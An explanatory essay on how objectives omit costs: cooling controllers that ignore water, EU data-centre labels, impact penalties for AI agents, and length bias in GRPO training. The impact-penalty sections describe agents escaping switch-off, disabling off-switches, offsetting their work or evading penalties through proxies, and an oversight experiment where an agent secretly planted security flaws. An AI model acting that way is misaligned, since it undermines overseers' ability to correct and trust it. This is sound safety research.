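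The 40 percent reduction was in energy used for cooling. Google equated it to a 15 percent reduction in PUE overhead, the part of PUE above 1. At a centre with a PUE of 1.20, that would lower PUE to 1.17 and total energy use by 2.5 percent.

A later version controlled the cooling directly instead of making recommendations. According to *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (2024), every five minutes it read thousands of sensors, predicted the effects of different actions and chose the settings that would use the least energy within its safety constraints. DeepMind's *Safety first AI autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* reports average energy savings of about 30 percent after a few months and describes plans to widen the system's limits as the technology matured.

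One of Google's operators was impressed that the system had learned to use winter conditions to make colder water than normal, which reduced the energy needed for cooling. Here too, the system replaced an input that its objective counts with one that it doesn't. This is harmless because using cold outdoor air, like using the outdoor heat that a heat pump draws on, takes nothing away from other uses. But the same objective would equally favor using scarce river water.

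Luo and colleagues, most of them at DeepMind and Google, published a fuller account of a related system at two other sites. One plant cooled several university buildings, and the other cooled a complex with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. The system used *reinforcement learning*, in which a program learns from rewards which actions to take. The reward for each five-minute step was minus the energy the plant used.

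Everything else the owners cared about had to be a constraint. Some constraints limited the settings the controller could choose. Another 24 limited the sensor readings that followed, which the controller had to predict. At each step it considered 100,000 permitted actions, discarded those it predicted would break a limit, and usually picked the one with the lowest predicted energy use. It left a margin for uncertainty in both predictions, and occasionally tried other actions to learn more.

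Luo and colleagues considered penalizing each violation instead, but found it "very hard to elicit specific penalty values". A building manager may know how warm a room can get without knowing how many kilowatt-hours a degree is worth. A limit also has a drawback. By the same logic as the first theorem, if a warmer room saves electricity, the controller has a reason to let the room warm to the limit. The limit therefore has to be a temperature the occupants would accept every day, not only in an emergency.

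Luo and colleagues tested the controller by alternating it daily with the existing rule-based one, so that both faced similar weather. It used about 9 percent less energy at one site and 13 percent less at the other. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that it also met the comfort constraints about as often as the controller it replaced. The survey counts these two experiments as evidence for reinforcement learning but excludes the data-centre results, because it requires a public primary source confirming that Google's controller used reinforcement learning. Luo and colleagues, however, describe their core algorithm as similar to the one in Google's data centres.

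The reward had no term for water, so the controller could gain by evaporating more water in the towers whenever this reduced the chillers' work. The plants could have achieved energy savings of 9 and 13 percent while using either more or less water, so the savings don't show whether the controller reduced the total cost of cooling.

### Adding water to the score

On 21 September 2026, the European Commission adopted a scheme that rates data centres on water as well as energy. Each centre gets one grade from A to G for PUE and another for *water usage effectiveness* (WUE), the litres of water it takes in per kilowatt-hour of computing. The European Parliament and Council then had two months to comment, according to Telecompaper's *EU approves data centre energy labelling scheme*. Data centres use about 1.5 percent of the world's electricity, and ManagEnergy's *EU takes steps to rate and set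 minimum standards for data centres* (2026) cites projections that their consumption will grow from 415 terawatt-hours a year to 945 by 2030.

The European Commission's *Annexes to the Delegated Act supplementing Directive (EU) 2023/1791* (2026), a draft from March, set the boundaries between grades. An A requires a PUE of at most 1.15 for energy or a WUE of at most 0.1 for water, and a G means a PUE above 1.9 or a WUE above 1. The evaporative centre in the example above would get an A for energy and a G for water, while the dry one would get a C and an A. A buyer who saw only PUE would think the evaporative centre was better overall.

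An earlier regulatory definition of water use counted only drinking water, so an operator could have improved its score by switching from tap water to river water. Linklaters' *Sustainability labelling for European data centres* (2026), a law firm's summary of the July draft, explains that the newer definition covers all freshwater, including rivers and groundwater, and may worsen the grades of centres that cool with those sources. The new definition counts only water that enters the centre, so it still leaves out the water that power stations evaporate to generate the centre's electricity. Dry cooling uses more electricity, so even if it uses no water on site, its total water use may be well above zero.

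The technology trade association CCIA Europe objects to the pairing. Its statement, *EU’s First-Ever Data Centre Rating Scheme Overlooks Engineering And Geographic Realities* (Peters, 2026), warns that operators could improve their water grade by choosing cooling that uses more energy and increases carbon emissions. This is true, but operators already faced the same trade-off under PUE alone, which does not count water use.

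A stronger objection is that the scheme applies the same criteria in Finland and southern Spain. How much saving a litre of water matters depends on who else needs it, so a grade that ignores location can encourage a Finnish operator to use electricity to save water that nobody is short of. The March draft required every label to come with a document explaining the trade-off between PUE and WUE and how local water stress affects the importance of WUE. Peters notes that the document's comparison of PUE with local weather doesn't change the grade. Readers have to adjust for local conditions themselves, and a bank or procurement office that sets a minimum grade may not do so.

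Adding water to the grade also does not fix the problem that more efficient servers can lower it. Uptime Institute's *Draft EED delegated regulation sidesteps critical issues* (2026) criticizes the draft for not addressing the efficiency of computing equipment. Take a centre with 1 MW of computing and 0.25 MW of overhead, which has a PUE of 1.25 and barely earns a B. If new servers cut computing power by 20 percent and overhead by 10 percent, as in the earlier table, total power falls from 1.25 to 1.025 MW, but PUE rises to 1.28 and the grade drops to a C. WUE has the same weakness because it also divides by computing energy. Correcting this requires a measure that includes what the computers produce, such as energy per AI answer.

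Operators with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment are due to receive their first labels by 15 August 2027. The Commission is also preparing minimum performance standards, with a consultation open until 14 December 2026 and a legislative proposal planned for the second quarter of 2027. Linklaters reports that a review of the scheme, due by the end of 2028, may cover indicators for computing equipment and a single composite score. To calculate that score, the Commission would have to decide how much weight to give a litre of water relative to a kilowatt-hour of energy, and whether to use the same weighting in Finland and Spain.

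## Charging an agent for its side effects

A designer who tells a delivery robot not to break a vase must separately tell it not to break a lamp or anything else in its way. An *impact penalty* replaces this list of prohibitions with a general penalty for side effects.

The objective penalizes the agent in proportion to how much it changes the world or its own options, whatever the change is. It treats change as another resource the agent uses, so the agent has to produce enough output to justify the change. This is meant to discourage *side effects*, which are changes the task did not call for.

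### Why the task needs a limit

Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, had very powerful systems in mind. An AI told to filter spam could succeed by shutting down the internet. They proposed giving such a system the utility

*U* = *u* − *μR*,

where *u* measures success at the task, *R* measures impact, and *μ* is the penalty coefficient.

They require *u* to have an upper limit that the AI can easily get close to. Suppose *u* is the number of paperclips made, and the AI's score is *u* minus its impact multiplied by *μ*, which is 1,000. Making 100 paperclips with an impact of 0.01 scores 100 − 10 = 90. Seizing a steelworks to make a million paperclips, with an impact of 0.9, scores 1,000,000 − 900 = 999,100. If *u* is capped at 100, the modest plan still scores 90, but the seizure scores 100 − 900 = −800. Doing nothing scores zero, so with this cap the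 AI will never accept an impact above 100/1,000, or 0.1.

To measure *R*, Armstrong and Levinstein compare the world with one in which the AI was never switched on. One of their proposals describes the world by billions of varied quantities, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. *R* is then the largest difference that switching on the AI makes to the probability of any combination of their values. Because *R* compares probabilities, the AI isn't penalized for large effects that nobody could have predicted, such as when it makes breakfast for a capricious voter who then tips a very close election.

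### The general form

Most later proposals fit a formula in Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*. At each step the agent receives

specified reward − *λ* · *d*(*s*, *b*),

where *s* is the current state of the world and *b* is the *baseline*, the state the designer compares it with. The *deviation measure* *d* says how far apart they are, and *λ* is the penalty coefficient.

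A good *λ* discourages needless damage but still lets the agent do its task. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) contrasts a robot that could break a vase by taking a shortcut with one that has to break eggs to make an omelette. Suppose the shortcut is worth 1 point, the omelette is worth 50, and breaking either the vase or the eggs counts as 2 units of deviation. Any *λ* between 0.5 and 25 saves the vase and still allows the omelette.

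### Choosing the baseline

The simplest baseline is the starting state, but an agent penalized for every departure from it has a reason to stop other people from changing things. Krakovna and colleagues showed this in a *gridworld*, a small board where an agent moves one square at a time. A conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry person, and the agent can reach its goal equally quickly whether or not it takes the dish off the belt. They scored behavior from 0 (undesired) to 1 (optimal). An agent with no penalty scored 0.8. Agents that compared their options with those in the starting state took the dish and scored 0.

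An *inaction baseline* instead compares the world with how it would be if the agent had never acted. The person would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent has no reason to interfere. But this baseline can cause *offsetting*, in which the agent undoes its own work. In another gridworld, the agent earned 50 points for saving a vase from falling off a belt. The vase breaks in the inaction baseline, so it counts as a deviation at every step it stays intact. Suppose the agent loses 2 points for each of those steps and 15 steps remain. It scores 50 − 30 = 20 if it leaves the vase safe, but 50 − 4 = 46 if it collects the reward and puts the vase back on the belt, so that the vase breaks two steps later. Several of the penalties that Krakovna and colleagues tested with this baseline produced this behavior.

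*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the *stepwise inaction baseline*, which compares each action with doing nothing for that one step. The agent is penalized once for moving the vase and gains nothing by putting it back. This comparison can miss delayed effects, because a vase that the agent has just placed on a belt is still intact one step later. The designer can account for them by simulating what would follow if the agent took the action and then did nothing, and comparing that with what would follow if it did nothing at that step either.

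But some offsetting is useful. In an example from Lindner and colleagues, an agent opens the front door to go shopping, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door behind it. Under the stepwise baseline with simulation, the agent is penalized for the broken vase when it opens the door and gets no credit for closing it. The inaction baseline would reward it for closing the door, but also for destroying the vase it had rescued from the belt. Lindner and colleagues suggest separating the consequences of finishing the task, which the agent should not undo, from the temporary changes it made along the way. They consider this an unsolved problem.

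Doing nothing is also a poor standard when it is dangerous. A car on a winding road crashes if the agent driving it stops steering. Krakovna and colleagues point out that the agent would receive no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, since the crash would have spilled it anyway. The designer needs a better default, such as following the road, and has to know enough about driving to specify it.

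### Relative reachability

If deviation is measured in the obvious way, by how hard it would be to get back to the baseline, the penalty reaches its maximum once the agent has done one thing it can't reverse. The agent is therefore penalized no more for breaking a hundred vases than for breaking one.

Relative reachability counts how many possibilities the agent has closed off. Let *ρ*(*x*, *y*) be the *reachability* of state *y* from state *x*. It is 1 if the agent is already there, 0 if it can never get there, and *γ*ⁿ if the quickest route takes *n* steps, where *γ* is a discount factor such as 0.99. A state ten steps away then has a reachability of about 0.90. The deviation is the average loss of reachability over all the states in the set *S*:

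*d*(*s*, *b*) = (1/|*S*|) Σ max(*ρ*(*b*, *y*) − *ρ*(*s*, *y*), 0).

The sum runs over every state *y*, and the "max" means that the agent pays for losses but gets no credit for gains.

In a third gridworld, a box blocks the way to the goal. The agent can take a short route by pushing the box into a corner, where it stays permanently, or a slightly longer route by pushing it aside. Neither push is fully reversible, because the agent ends up on the other side of the box. Suppose there are 40 possible arrangements of agent and box, all reachable from the baseline. After pushing the box aside, the agent can still reach 36, and after pushing it into the corner only 10. Without discounting, the deviations are 4/40 = 0.1 and 30/40 = 0.75. The simpler measure is 1 in both cases, so it gives the agent no reason to take the longer route. In the experiment, agents using the simpler measure scored 0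 with every baseline, while those using relative reachability came close to 1.

Calculating relative reachability exactly requires comparing every pair of states, which means a trillion pairs in an environment with a million states. The measure also weights every state equally, although people care about some far more than others.

### Attainable utility preservation

Attainable utility preservation (AUP), the method in *Conservative Agency*, replaces the list of states with a set of *auxiliary goals*, which the agent never pursues but has to remain able to pursue. For each auxiliary goal *i*, let *Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) be the total discounted reward the agent could collect if it took action *a* in state *s* and then pursued that goal as well as possible. Writing ∅ for doing nothing, Turner and colleagues define

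Penalty(*s*, *a*) = Σ |*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅)|,

Scale(*s*) = Σ *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅),

and give the agent the reward

*R*(*s*, *a*) − *λ* · Penalty(*s*, *a*)/Scale(*s*).

Scale is the agent's total ability to achieve the auxiliary goals if it does nothing for one step.

| Auxiliary goal | Value after doing nothing | Value after the action | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| 2 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
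| 3 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Total | 20 | 19 | 3 |

Penalty is 3 and Scale is 20, so at *λ* = 0.67 the agent pays 0.67 × 3/20, or about 0.10.

The penalty covers the agent's gain on goal 3 as well as its loss on goal 1. Penalizing gains, though it seems perverse, discourages the agent from escaping when somebody wants to switch it off. Escaping would leave it better able to achieve almost every goal than doing nothing would, so a penalty on losses alone would not deter it.

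The auxiliary goals can be random. Turner and colleagues argue that an agent's abilities to achieve different goals tend to rise and fall together. For example, spilled paint hinders every goal that involves a clean floor. If so, an agent that preserves its ability to achieve many arbitrary goals will often preserve its ability to achieve the one its designers should have specified, and the designers can still correct it.

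### What dividing by Scale does

Scale is itself a denominator, and it keeps the charge from depending on the arbitrary units of the auxiliary rewards. Multiplying all of those rewards by 100 would make both Penalty and Scale 100 times larger, so the charge would stay the same.

But Scale also grows when the agent gains more options, so the penalty for the same change shrinks. An action that adds 10 to the total value of the auxiliary goals incurs a penalty of 0.5*λ* when Scale is 20 but only 0.005*λ* when Scale is 2,000.

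This penalizes gradual growth much less than sudden growth. Suppose an agent increases every auxiliary value by 10 percent at each step. Each step adds a penalty of 0.1*λ*, so after 49 steps the total is 4.9*λ* (ignoring the discount on later penalties), and the agent has about 107 times the options it started with. Gaining them in a single step would have added a penalty of about 106*λ*. At *λ* = 0.67, the penalty for the 49 steps is about 3.3, which is more than the reward for a task worth 1 point. If the task reward grows with the agent's options, it could easily exceed the penalty.

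A designer can remove this discount by calculating Scale once, in the starting state. Changing the units of the auxiliary rewards still makes no difference, but the penalty for growing 107-fold is now about 106*λ*, however many steps it takes. *Conservative Agency* also allows the designer to divide by the penalty for some mild action. This removes the discount only if the mild action's penalty doesn't grow with the agent's options.

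### Tests in small and large worlds

Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five gridworlds, using 30 random auxiliary goals and *λ* = 0.67. The agent received 1 point for completing the task. They also subtracted 2 points for the side effect, but the agent did not see this deduction.

| Side effect to avoid | AUP | Relative reachability | No penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a crate into a corner | pass | pass | fail |
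| Bumping into a person | pass | pass | fail |
| Disabling the off-switch | pass | fail | fail |
| Putting a rescued vase back on the belt | pass | fail | pass |
| Stopping a pallet on its way to a person | pass | pass | pass |

The comparison doesn't show that random goals work better than reachability, because the agents also differed in their baselines and penalties. The relative reachability agent used the inaction baseline and was penalized only for losses. Turner and colleagues expect that it would pass all five tests with AUP's baseline and a penalty for changes in either direction. Variants of AUP support this, since AUP stopped the pallet with the starting-state baseline, put the vase back with the inaction baseline, and disabled the off-switch when penalized only for losses. The AUP agent that passed all five tests also had a perfect model of its world and looked nine steps ahead.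 A version that learned without a model failed the off-switch test because its comparison with one step of inaction missed the delayed effect.

Five random auxiliary goals were enough to prevent the side effect with the crate. But raising *λ* above 1 kept the agent from finishing. Reaching the goal ends the episode, which reduces every auxiliary value to zero. Penalty then equals Scale, so the agent's net reward for finishing is 1 − *λ*, which is negative when *λ* is above 1.

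*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) moved to SafeLife, a game with billions of possible states in which patterns of cells grow and die by simple rules. The agent earned rewards for building gray patterns or removing red cells. The experimenters counted damage to green patterns as a side effect, but this damage did not affect the agent's task reward. This time the agent had a single auxiliary goal. It first explored at random for 100,000 steps, and a neural network learned to compress what the agent saw into one number, which served as the auxiliary reward.

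| Task | Side effects, as a share of those without a penalty | Task reward, compared with no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | 27.8% | higher |
| Remove red cells | about 75% | about the same |
| Build patterns, many green cells | 63% | lower |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 111% |

A simpler method penalized the agent for every cell that differed from the starting state. With this penalty, the agent did less damage than with AUP on the second and third tasks, but it earned less reward, and on the last task it usually earned none. AUP's advantage was greatest where the world changed by itself.

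These results are encouraging but uneven. The experimenters tuned the settings on the first task and tested each agent on the levels it had trained on. In separate runs on the first task, the same default settings left just over half of the side effects, rather than 27.8 percent. Turner and colleagues also found that *λ* = 0.5, five times the default, made the agent more cautious, and that at still higher values it stopped moving. This version of AUP averages the changes in value without dividing by Scale, so these experiments don't test the effect of that denominator.

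### The chemical plant

You can't tell whether a change is harmful by measuring its size. Lindner and colleagues imagine an AI that runs a chemical plant and is penalized for the mass of waste it releases, relative to an idle plant. Suppose it can choose between two reactions that each yield 10 units of product, one emitting 2 kg of toxic waste and the other 6 kg of oxygen. The penalty favors the toxic reaction because it releases less mass.

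| *λ* (units of product per kg) | Toxic reaction | Oxygen reaction | Shut down | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 | either reaction |
| 1 | 8 | 4 | 0 | toxic |
| 4 | 2 | −14 | 0 | toxic |
| 5 | 0 | −20 | 0 | toxic or shut down |
| 6 | −2 | −26 | 0 | shut down |

The toxic reaction scores 10 − 2*λ* and the oxygen reaction 10 − 6*λ*, so the AI prefers the toxic reaction at every positive *λ*. When *λ* exceeds 5, it shuts the plant down. The penalty makes the AI's choice worse here, because without it both reactions score 10 and the AI has no reason to prefer the toxic one.

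The mistake is in the deviation measure, so no value of *λ* can correct it. If the designer gives each kilogram of toxic waste a weight of *w* and each kilogram of oxygen a weight of 1, the AI prefers the oxygen reaction when 2*w* > 6, or *w* > 3. Nobody would dispute that toxic waste should count for more, but with less familiar chemicals the designer would need to know which ones do harm, and the penalty was supposed to make that unnecessary. A penalty on size also discourages good side effects. If the AI discovered a free way to capture carbon dioxide while it worked, doing so would increase its penalty.

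AUP can account for such judgments if the designer chooses the auxiliary goals deliberately. A goal of keeping the river fit for fish would put a large penalty on toxic waste and a small one on oxygen. But the designer is again deciding what matters, and can again leave something out.

### When the useful range of *λ* is narrow

The usual way to set *λ* is to start high, so that the agent does nothing, and lower it until the agent does something useful. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that one small step may take the agent straight from doing nothing to doing something dangerous. Suppose a careful plan produces 8 units of output with an impact of 2, and a reckless plan produces 10 with an impact of 3.5. The careful plan beats the reckless one when *λ* is above 2/1.5, or about 1.33, and beats doing nothing when *λ* is below 8/2, or 4.

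Now suppose that acting at all disturbs the world by some further amount, whichever plan the agent follows.

| Extra disturbance from acting | Impact of careful plan | Impact of reckless plan | *λ* that selects the careful plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 3.5 | 1.33 to 4 |
| 3 | 5 | 6.5 | 1.33 to 1.6 |
| 10 | 12 | 13.5 | none |

In the second row, a designer who lowers *λ* by 1 at a time sees the agent do nothing at 2 and choose the reckless plan at 1. In the third row, smaller steps wouldn't help, because the agent does nothing until *λ* falls below about 0.74 and then chooses the reckless plan.

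Lindner and colleagues expect this problem wherever ordinary actions have large, chaotic consequences. It would be worse for a very capable agent, which could predict more of those consequences. If an agent knows that moving its arm will change next month's weather, it has to count that change as part of its impact. Describing the world more coarsely helps. So does comparing probabilities instead of particular histories, because random events would have disturbed the weather anyway.

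A cap sometimes works where a penalty fails, as in the earlier example with increasing returns. In the third row, an agent with an impact cap of 12 chooses the careful plan. But the designer has to know to set the cap at 12 and not 13.5.

Armstrong and Levinstein point out that a powerful AI might have a large impact simply because people learn that it did something, which could affect economic policy and the development of other AI. They therefore look for ways to exempt the effect that the designer wants from the penalty. In one proposal, two AIs help to aim a laser at an asteroid heading for Earth. Each computes one coordinate and assumes that the other AI is off, in which case the laser would miss and giving the correct coordinate would have little impact. Because both are on, the two coordinates aim the laser correctly and it deflects the asteroid. The method fails if either AI can see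 that the other is running.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi) avoids trading impact against output by ranking five objectives, with low impact (an extension of AUP) above a bounded task reward. The bound again matters because a large enough task reward could otherwise outweigh any fixed weight on low impact. A strict ranking makes the impact measure even more important, because the agent will do its task only in ways that add nothing to its measured impact.

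### Three readings of *λ*

Researchers interpret *λ* in three ways, which can recommend different values.

*λ* can be a unit conversion. At the chemical plant, *λ* = 3 means that a kilogram of waste is as bad as 3 units of product are good. If the designer starts counting product in dozens, *λ* has to fall to 0.25 to keep the AI's choices the same.

Turner and colleagues suggest that *λ* loosely expresses "the designer's beliefs about the extent to which *R* might be misspecified." The less a designer trusts the specified reward, the higher *λ* should be. Sometimes the right value can be calculated exactly. If there is a 10 percent chance that a waste product does 20 units of harm per kilogram, and otherwise it does none, the expected harm is 2 per kilogram, so *λ* should be 2. But *λ* also depends on the units of reward, since counting product in dozens changes *λ* but not the designer's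 beliefs. The calculation is also only possible for harms that someone has thought of.

On the third reading, *λ* is the shadow price of a limit on impact. Its value then depends on how much more the agent could achieve if the limit were slightly looser. If engineers double the amount of product made per kilogram of waste, the shadow price of a fixed limit may double, even though the waste is no more harmful and the designer is no less confident in the reward.

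### The case for a penalty on impact

The main argument for impact penalties is that impact is easier to specify than everything people value. Naiff and Goel (2023) observe in *Low-impact agency* that people who disagree completely about whether an invasion is good would still agree that it has a large impact. Where people disagree about impact, a designer can cautiously count an action as impactful if anyone thinks it is. Overestimating impact reduces output somewhat, but underestimating it may cause irreparable damage.

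The measure can also be rough. Few people value the moon for itself, but making it disappear would affect many things they do value, so penalizing an agent for changing the moon would help protect those things. A rough measure can help where damage usually involves a larger change than careful work does, as with the box and the corner. The chemical plant is a hard case because the harmful change is smaller than the harmless one.

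The argument weakens as agents become more powerful. Relative reachability and AUP both measure only what the agent itself can do. Naiff and Goel note that an agent might therefore avoid a penalty on its own gains by building a second agent or persuading a person to act for it. A powerful agent might also change a great deal while keeping its own options open. Naiff and Goel think that measures based on the state of the world, such as Armstrong and Levinstein's, which uses billions of quantities, would be less prone to these problems.

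### Adjusting *λ* during use

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, let feedback set *λ*. The designer chooses a target rate *α* for bad outcomes, and after each action the system updates

*λ*(next) = *λ* + *η*(*loss* − *α*),

where *loss* is 1 after a bad outcome and 0 otherwise, and *η* sets the size of the adjustment. With *α* = 0.05 and *η* = 0.3, a bad outcome raises *λ* by 0.285 and a good one lowers it by 0.015. It takes 19 good outcomes to undo the effect of one bad one, which is why the rate settles at 1 in 20 or lower.

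They drop Scale, since *λ* is now adjustable, and replace AUP's auxiliary goals with scores from a group of overseers, such as weaker AI models. The penalty adds up how much each overseer's score for an action differs from its score for a safe default. They prove that the long-run rate of bad outcomes is at most *α*, even if an adversary chooses the situations. The proof assumes that the default never causes a bad outcome and that every other action carries some penalty.

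One test of the method used 300 real software problems. For each problem, an AI agent wrote a short, a medium and a long solution, and about half the time the experimenters secretly told it to put a security flaw in the long one. Ten weaker models reviewed each solution, and the short one served as the default. Always choosing the long solution solved 29.0 percent of the problems but let flaws through on 55.0 percent. Always choosing the short one solved 12.0 percent with no flaws. With a target of 5 percent for flaws, the method let them through on 5.0 percent and solved 14.3 percent of the problems, gaining only 2.3 of the 17 percentage points between always choosing the short solution and always choosing the long one.

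A gridworld test compared the method with an AUP penalty with *λ* fixed at 0.2. The agent had to cross a grid without harming animals that were common in summer and scarce in winter. Both versions caused harm on about 22 to 23 percent of steps, but the adjustable one earned a reward of 70, compared with 62 for the fixed one, because it took more risks when the danger was low.

With this method, the designer chooses a target such as 5 percent instead of a *λ* such as 0.2. The target is easier to discuss and remains meaningful when conditions change. But somebody now has to recognize bad outcomes soon after they happen, whereas the original impact penalties were meant to cover harms that nobody had defined. An agent also can't learn the right *λ* from a disaster that must not happen even once, and Overman and Bayati say the method is less suited to very rare catastrophes.

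Adjusting *λ* also cannot correct a bad deviation measure. Suppose the chemical plant starts with *λ* = 1 and is still penalized for waste by mass. Each day of toxic emissions counts as a bad outcome. With the same 5 percent target, the plant runs the toxic reaction for 15 days, until *λ* passes 5, and then stands idle for 19 days. After that, it repeatedly runs the toxic reaction for one day and stands idle for 19. The rate of bad outcomes approaches the target, but the plant never uses the oxygen reaction. To change that, the designer would need overseers who can distinguish oxygen from toxic waste.

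## Charging a language model for the length of its reasoning

Developers already penalize language models for using a resource, tokens, when they train them to reason. A *token* is about a short word or part of one. A reasoning model writes out its working in tokens before it answers, and each token takes computing time, which costs money. Wu, Cao and colleagues (2025) note in *Beyond Token Length* that some models write thousands of tokens when asked for 2 plus 3. Ordinary training does little to discourage this because, as Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, a correct answer earns the same reward whether it takes 50 tokens or 2,000.

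Generating tokens also takes time that could be used for something else. In *DLER*, a paper from NVIDIA, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025) shortened a model's answers and used the time saved to generate several at once. This raised accuracy on a mathematics competition by 27 percent in the same waiting time.

Long reasoning can even make a single answer worse. Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, trained copies of several models with length charges of different strengths. One model got its best score on the 2024 AIME, an American math competition for high-school students, when its answers averaged about 6,600 tokens. It scored 24.7 percent at that length, compared with 19.5 percent when there was no charge and its answers averaged over 12,000 tokens. But when the researchers sampled many answers to each question, the most common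 answer generally kept improving as answers got longer. A developer who takes a vote among many answers may therefore want longer reasoning than one who uses a single answer.

### How GRPO compares answers

Many developers train reasoning models with *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO). For each question, the model writes a group of answers, often 16, and a checker gives each a reward *R*, usually 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. GRPO turns each reward into an *advantage*:

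*A* = (*R* − group mean) / (group standard deviation).

Training then makes the tokens in answers with a positive advantage more likely and those in answers with a negative advantage less likely. If two answers in a group of four are right, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the right answers get +1 and the wrong ones −1. If only one is right, it gets +1.73 and the others get −0.58 each. If all four are right or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the group has no effect on training.

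### A denominator nobody chose

GRPO also divides each answer's contribution to training by its length. With two right answers and two wrong ones, the weights are as follows.

| Answer | Tokens | Advantage | Weight on each token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 100 | +1 | +0.01 |
| Right | 1,000 | +1 | +0.001 |
| Wrong | 100 | −1 | −0.01 |
| Wrong | 1,000 | −1 | −0.001 |

When the score is divided by the answer's length, training discourages a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens a tenth as much per token as one of 100. It also encourages a right answer of 100 tokens ten times as much per token as one of 1,000. A larger denominator brings any score closer to zero, so ratios favor small scale when the score is positive and large scale when it is negative. Dividing by length therefore favors short right answers and long wrong ones.

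The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its logarithm is the sum of their logarithms. The update that raises expected reward fastest uses that whole sum. Dividing by length, which is not part of the math of maximizing reward, replaces the sum with an average, and the model controls how many tokens the average includes.

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) identified this bias. The answers of R1-Zero, a model from the company DeepSeek, had kept getting longer during training, and many researchers took this as a sign that it was learning to reason more deeply. The paper argued that the length division could account for part of the growth.

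They found the same division in all five open-source implementations of PPO they checked, although the published formula for PPO, an older training method, doesn't include it. They suspect that programmers carried it over from *pretraining*, the earlier stage in which a model learns to predict text. Pretraining software packs text into blocks of one fixed length, so dividing by the length only changes the scale. When the model can choose how much to write, the same division gives it an incentive to change the length of its answers.

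The correction, Dr. GRPO (for "GRPO done right"), divides by a constant, such as the maximum permitted length. It also stops dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards, because that division gives some questions more weight than others. With 16 answers, the standard deviation is 0.5 if 8 are right but only 0.24 if 15 are, so the same difference in reward counts about twice as much on the easier question.

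To test the correction, they trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on mathematics problems with GRPO and with Dr. GRPO. Answers grew longer under both methods as the reward rose. Under GRPO they kept growing after the reward's rise had slowed, while Dr. GRPO limited the growth. On five mathematics tests, Dr. GRPO's wrong answers were much shorter and its accuracy held up. Because Dr. GRPO removes two denominators at once, this comparison can't isolate the effect of dividing by length. But dividing by length should lengthen wrong answers in particular, and Dr. GRPO shortened those answers.

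Without the division, long answers contribute far more to each update than short ones, so the updates vary more. *ΔL Normalization* (He, Luo and colleagues) traces unstable training to this variation in length, and argues that the existing ways of normalizing, including GRPO's and Dr. GRPO's, either bias the update or leave other problems.

### How much the bias matters

The bias appears to be modest in GRPO itself. The advantages in a group sum to zero, so the pull toward short right answers and the pull toward long wrong ones have equal total weight. For this reason, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) describe the effect on GRPO training as "not very significant" in *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) provides some support. It compared training on right answers alone with training on wrong answers alone, and found the same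 performance trends after switching to the unbiased method.

Liu, Yin and colleagues found a larger effect in a related method, *group sequence policy optimization* (GSPO). Both methods make several updates from one batch of answers. To keep the model from changing too much during these updates, they ignore text whose probability has moved past a limit, which is called *clipping*. GRPO clips single tokens, but GSPO clips whole answers, and with the usual settings it discards more wrong answers than right ones. The remaining answers are mostly right, so the pull toward short answers is stronger than the pull toward long ones.

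In a comparison that changed only the training formula, a model that reads images and text wrote longer answers under GRPO and progressively shorter ones under GSPO. When Liu, Yin and colleagues added harder mathematics problems to the training questions, answers under GSPO grew longer instead.

They corrected GSPO by multiplying each answer's contribution by its length, which cancels the division.

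| Model | Method | Average tokens | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | GSPO | 2,611 | 11.8% | 11.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Corrected | 3,940 | 14.7% | 13.9% |
| Qwen3-30B | GSPO | 6,757 | 76.7% | 59.2% |
| Qwen3-30B | Corrected | 11,014 | 83.6% | 76.3% |

Here the accidental charge had made answers too short, and removing it improved accuracy at the price of 50 to 60 percent more tokens.

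Dividing by length also distorts training more when the answers to one question vary more in length. If they were all equally long, the division would not favor any of them. Nohara and colleagues found that GRPO training was stable for a model whose answers to the same question had a standard deviation in length of 45 percent of the mean. For another model, with a standard deviation of 110 percent of the mean, training was unstable and failed to suppress long wrong answers.

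In an extreme case, the division can make a model less likely to succeed. Schwab (2026), in *Ascent Conditions for Length-Normalized Single-Rollout Policy Updates*, analyzes a related method that takes one answer per question and compares it with the average reward. One example has three possible outcomes:

| Outcome | Probability | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| Failure | 10% | 100 |
| Short success | 10% | 1 |
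| Long success | 80% | 100 |

Because of the division, the short success counts 100 times as much as the long one each time it occurs. Raising its score also lowers the scores of the other two outcomes in proportion to their probabilities, so the long success's score drops most. The average update makes the short success more likely, but the long success loses more probability than the short one gains, so failure becomes more likely too. Without the division, the average update would make failure less likely.

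With these probabilities, the reversal happens only if the short success is more than about 33 times shorter than the other outcomes. The harm may also be temporary. In one of Schwab's simulations, training with the division lost ground at first, then recovered and overtook training without it.

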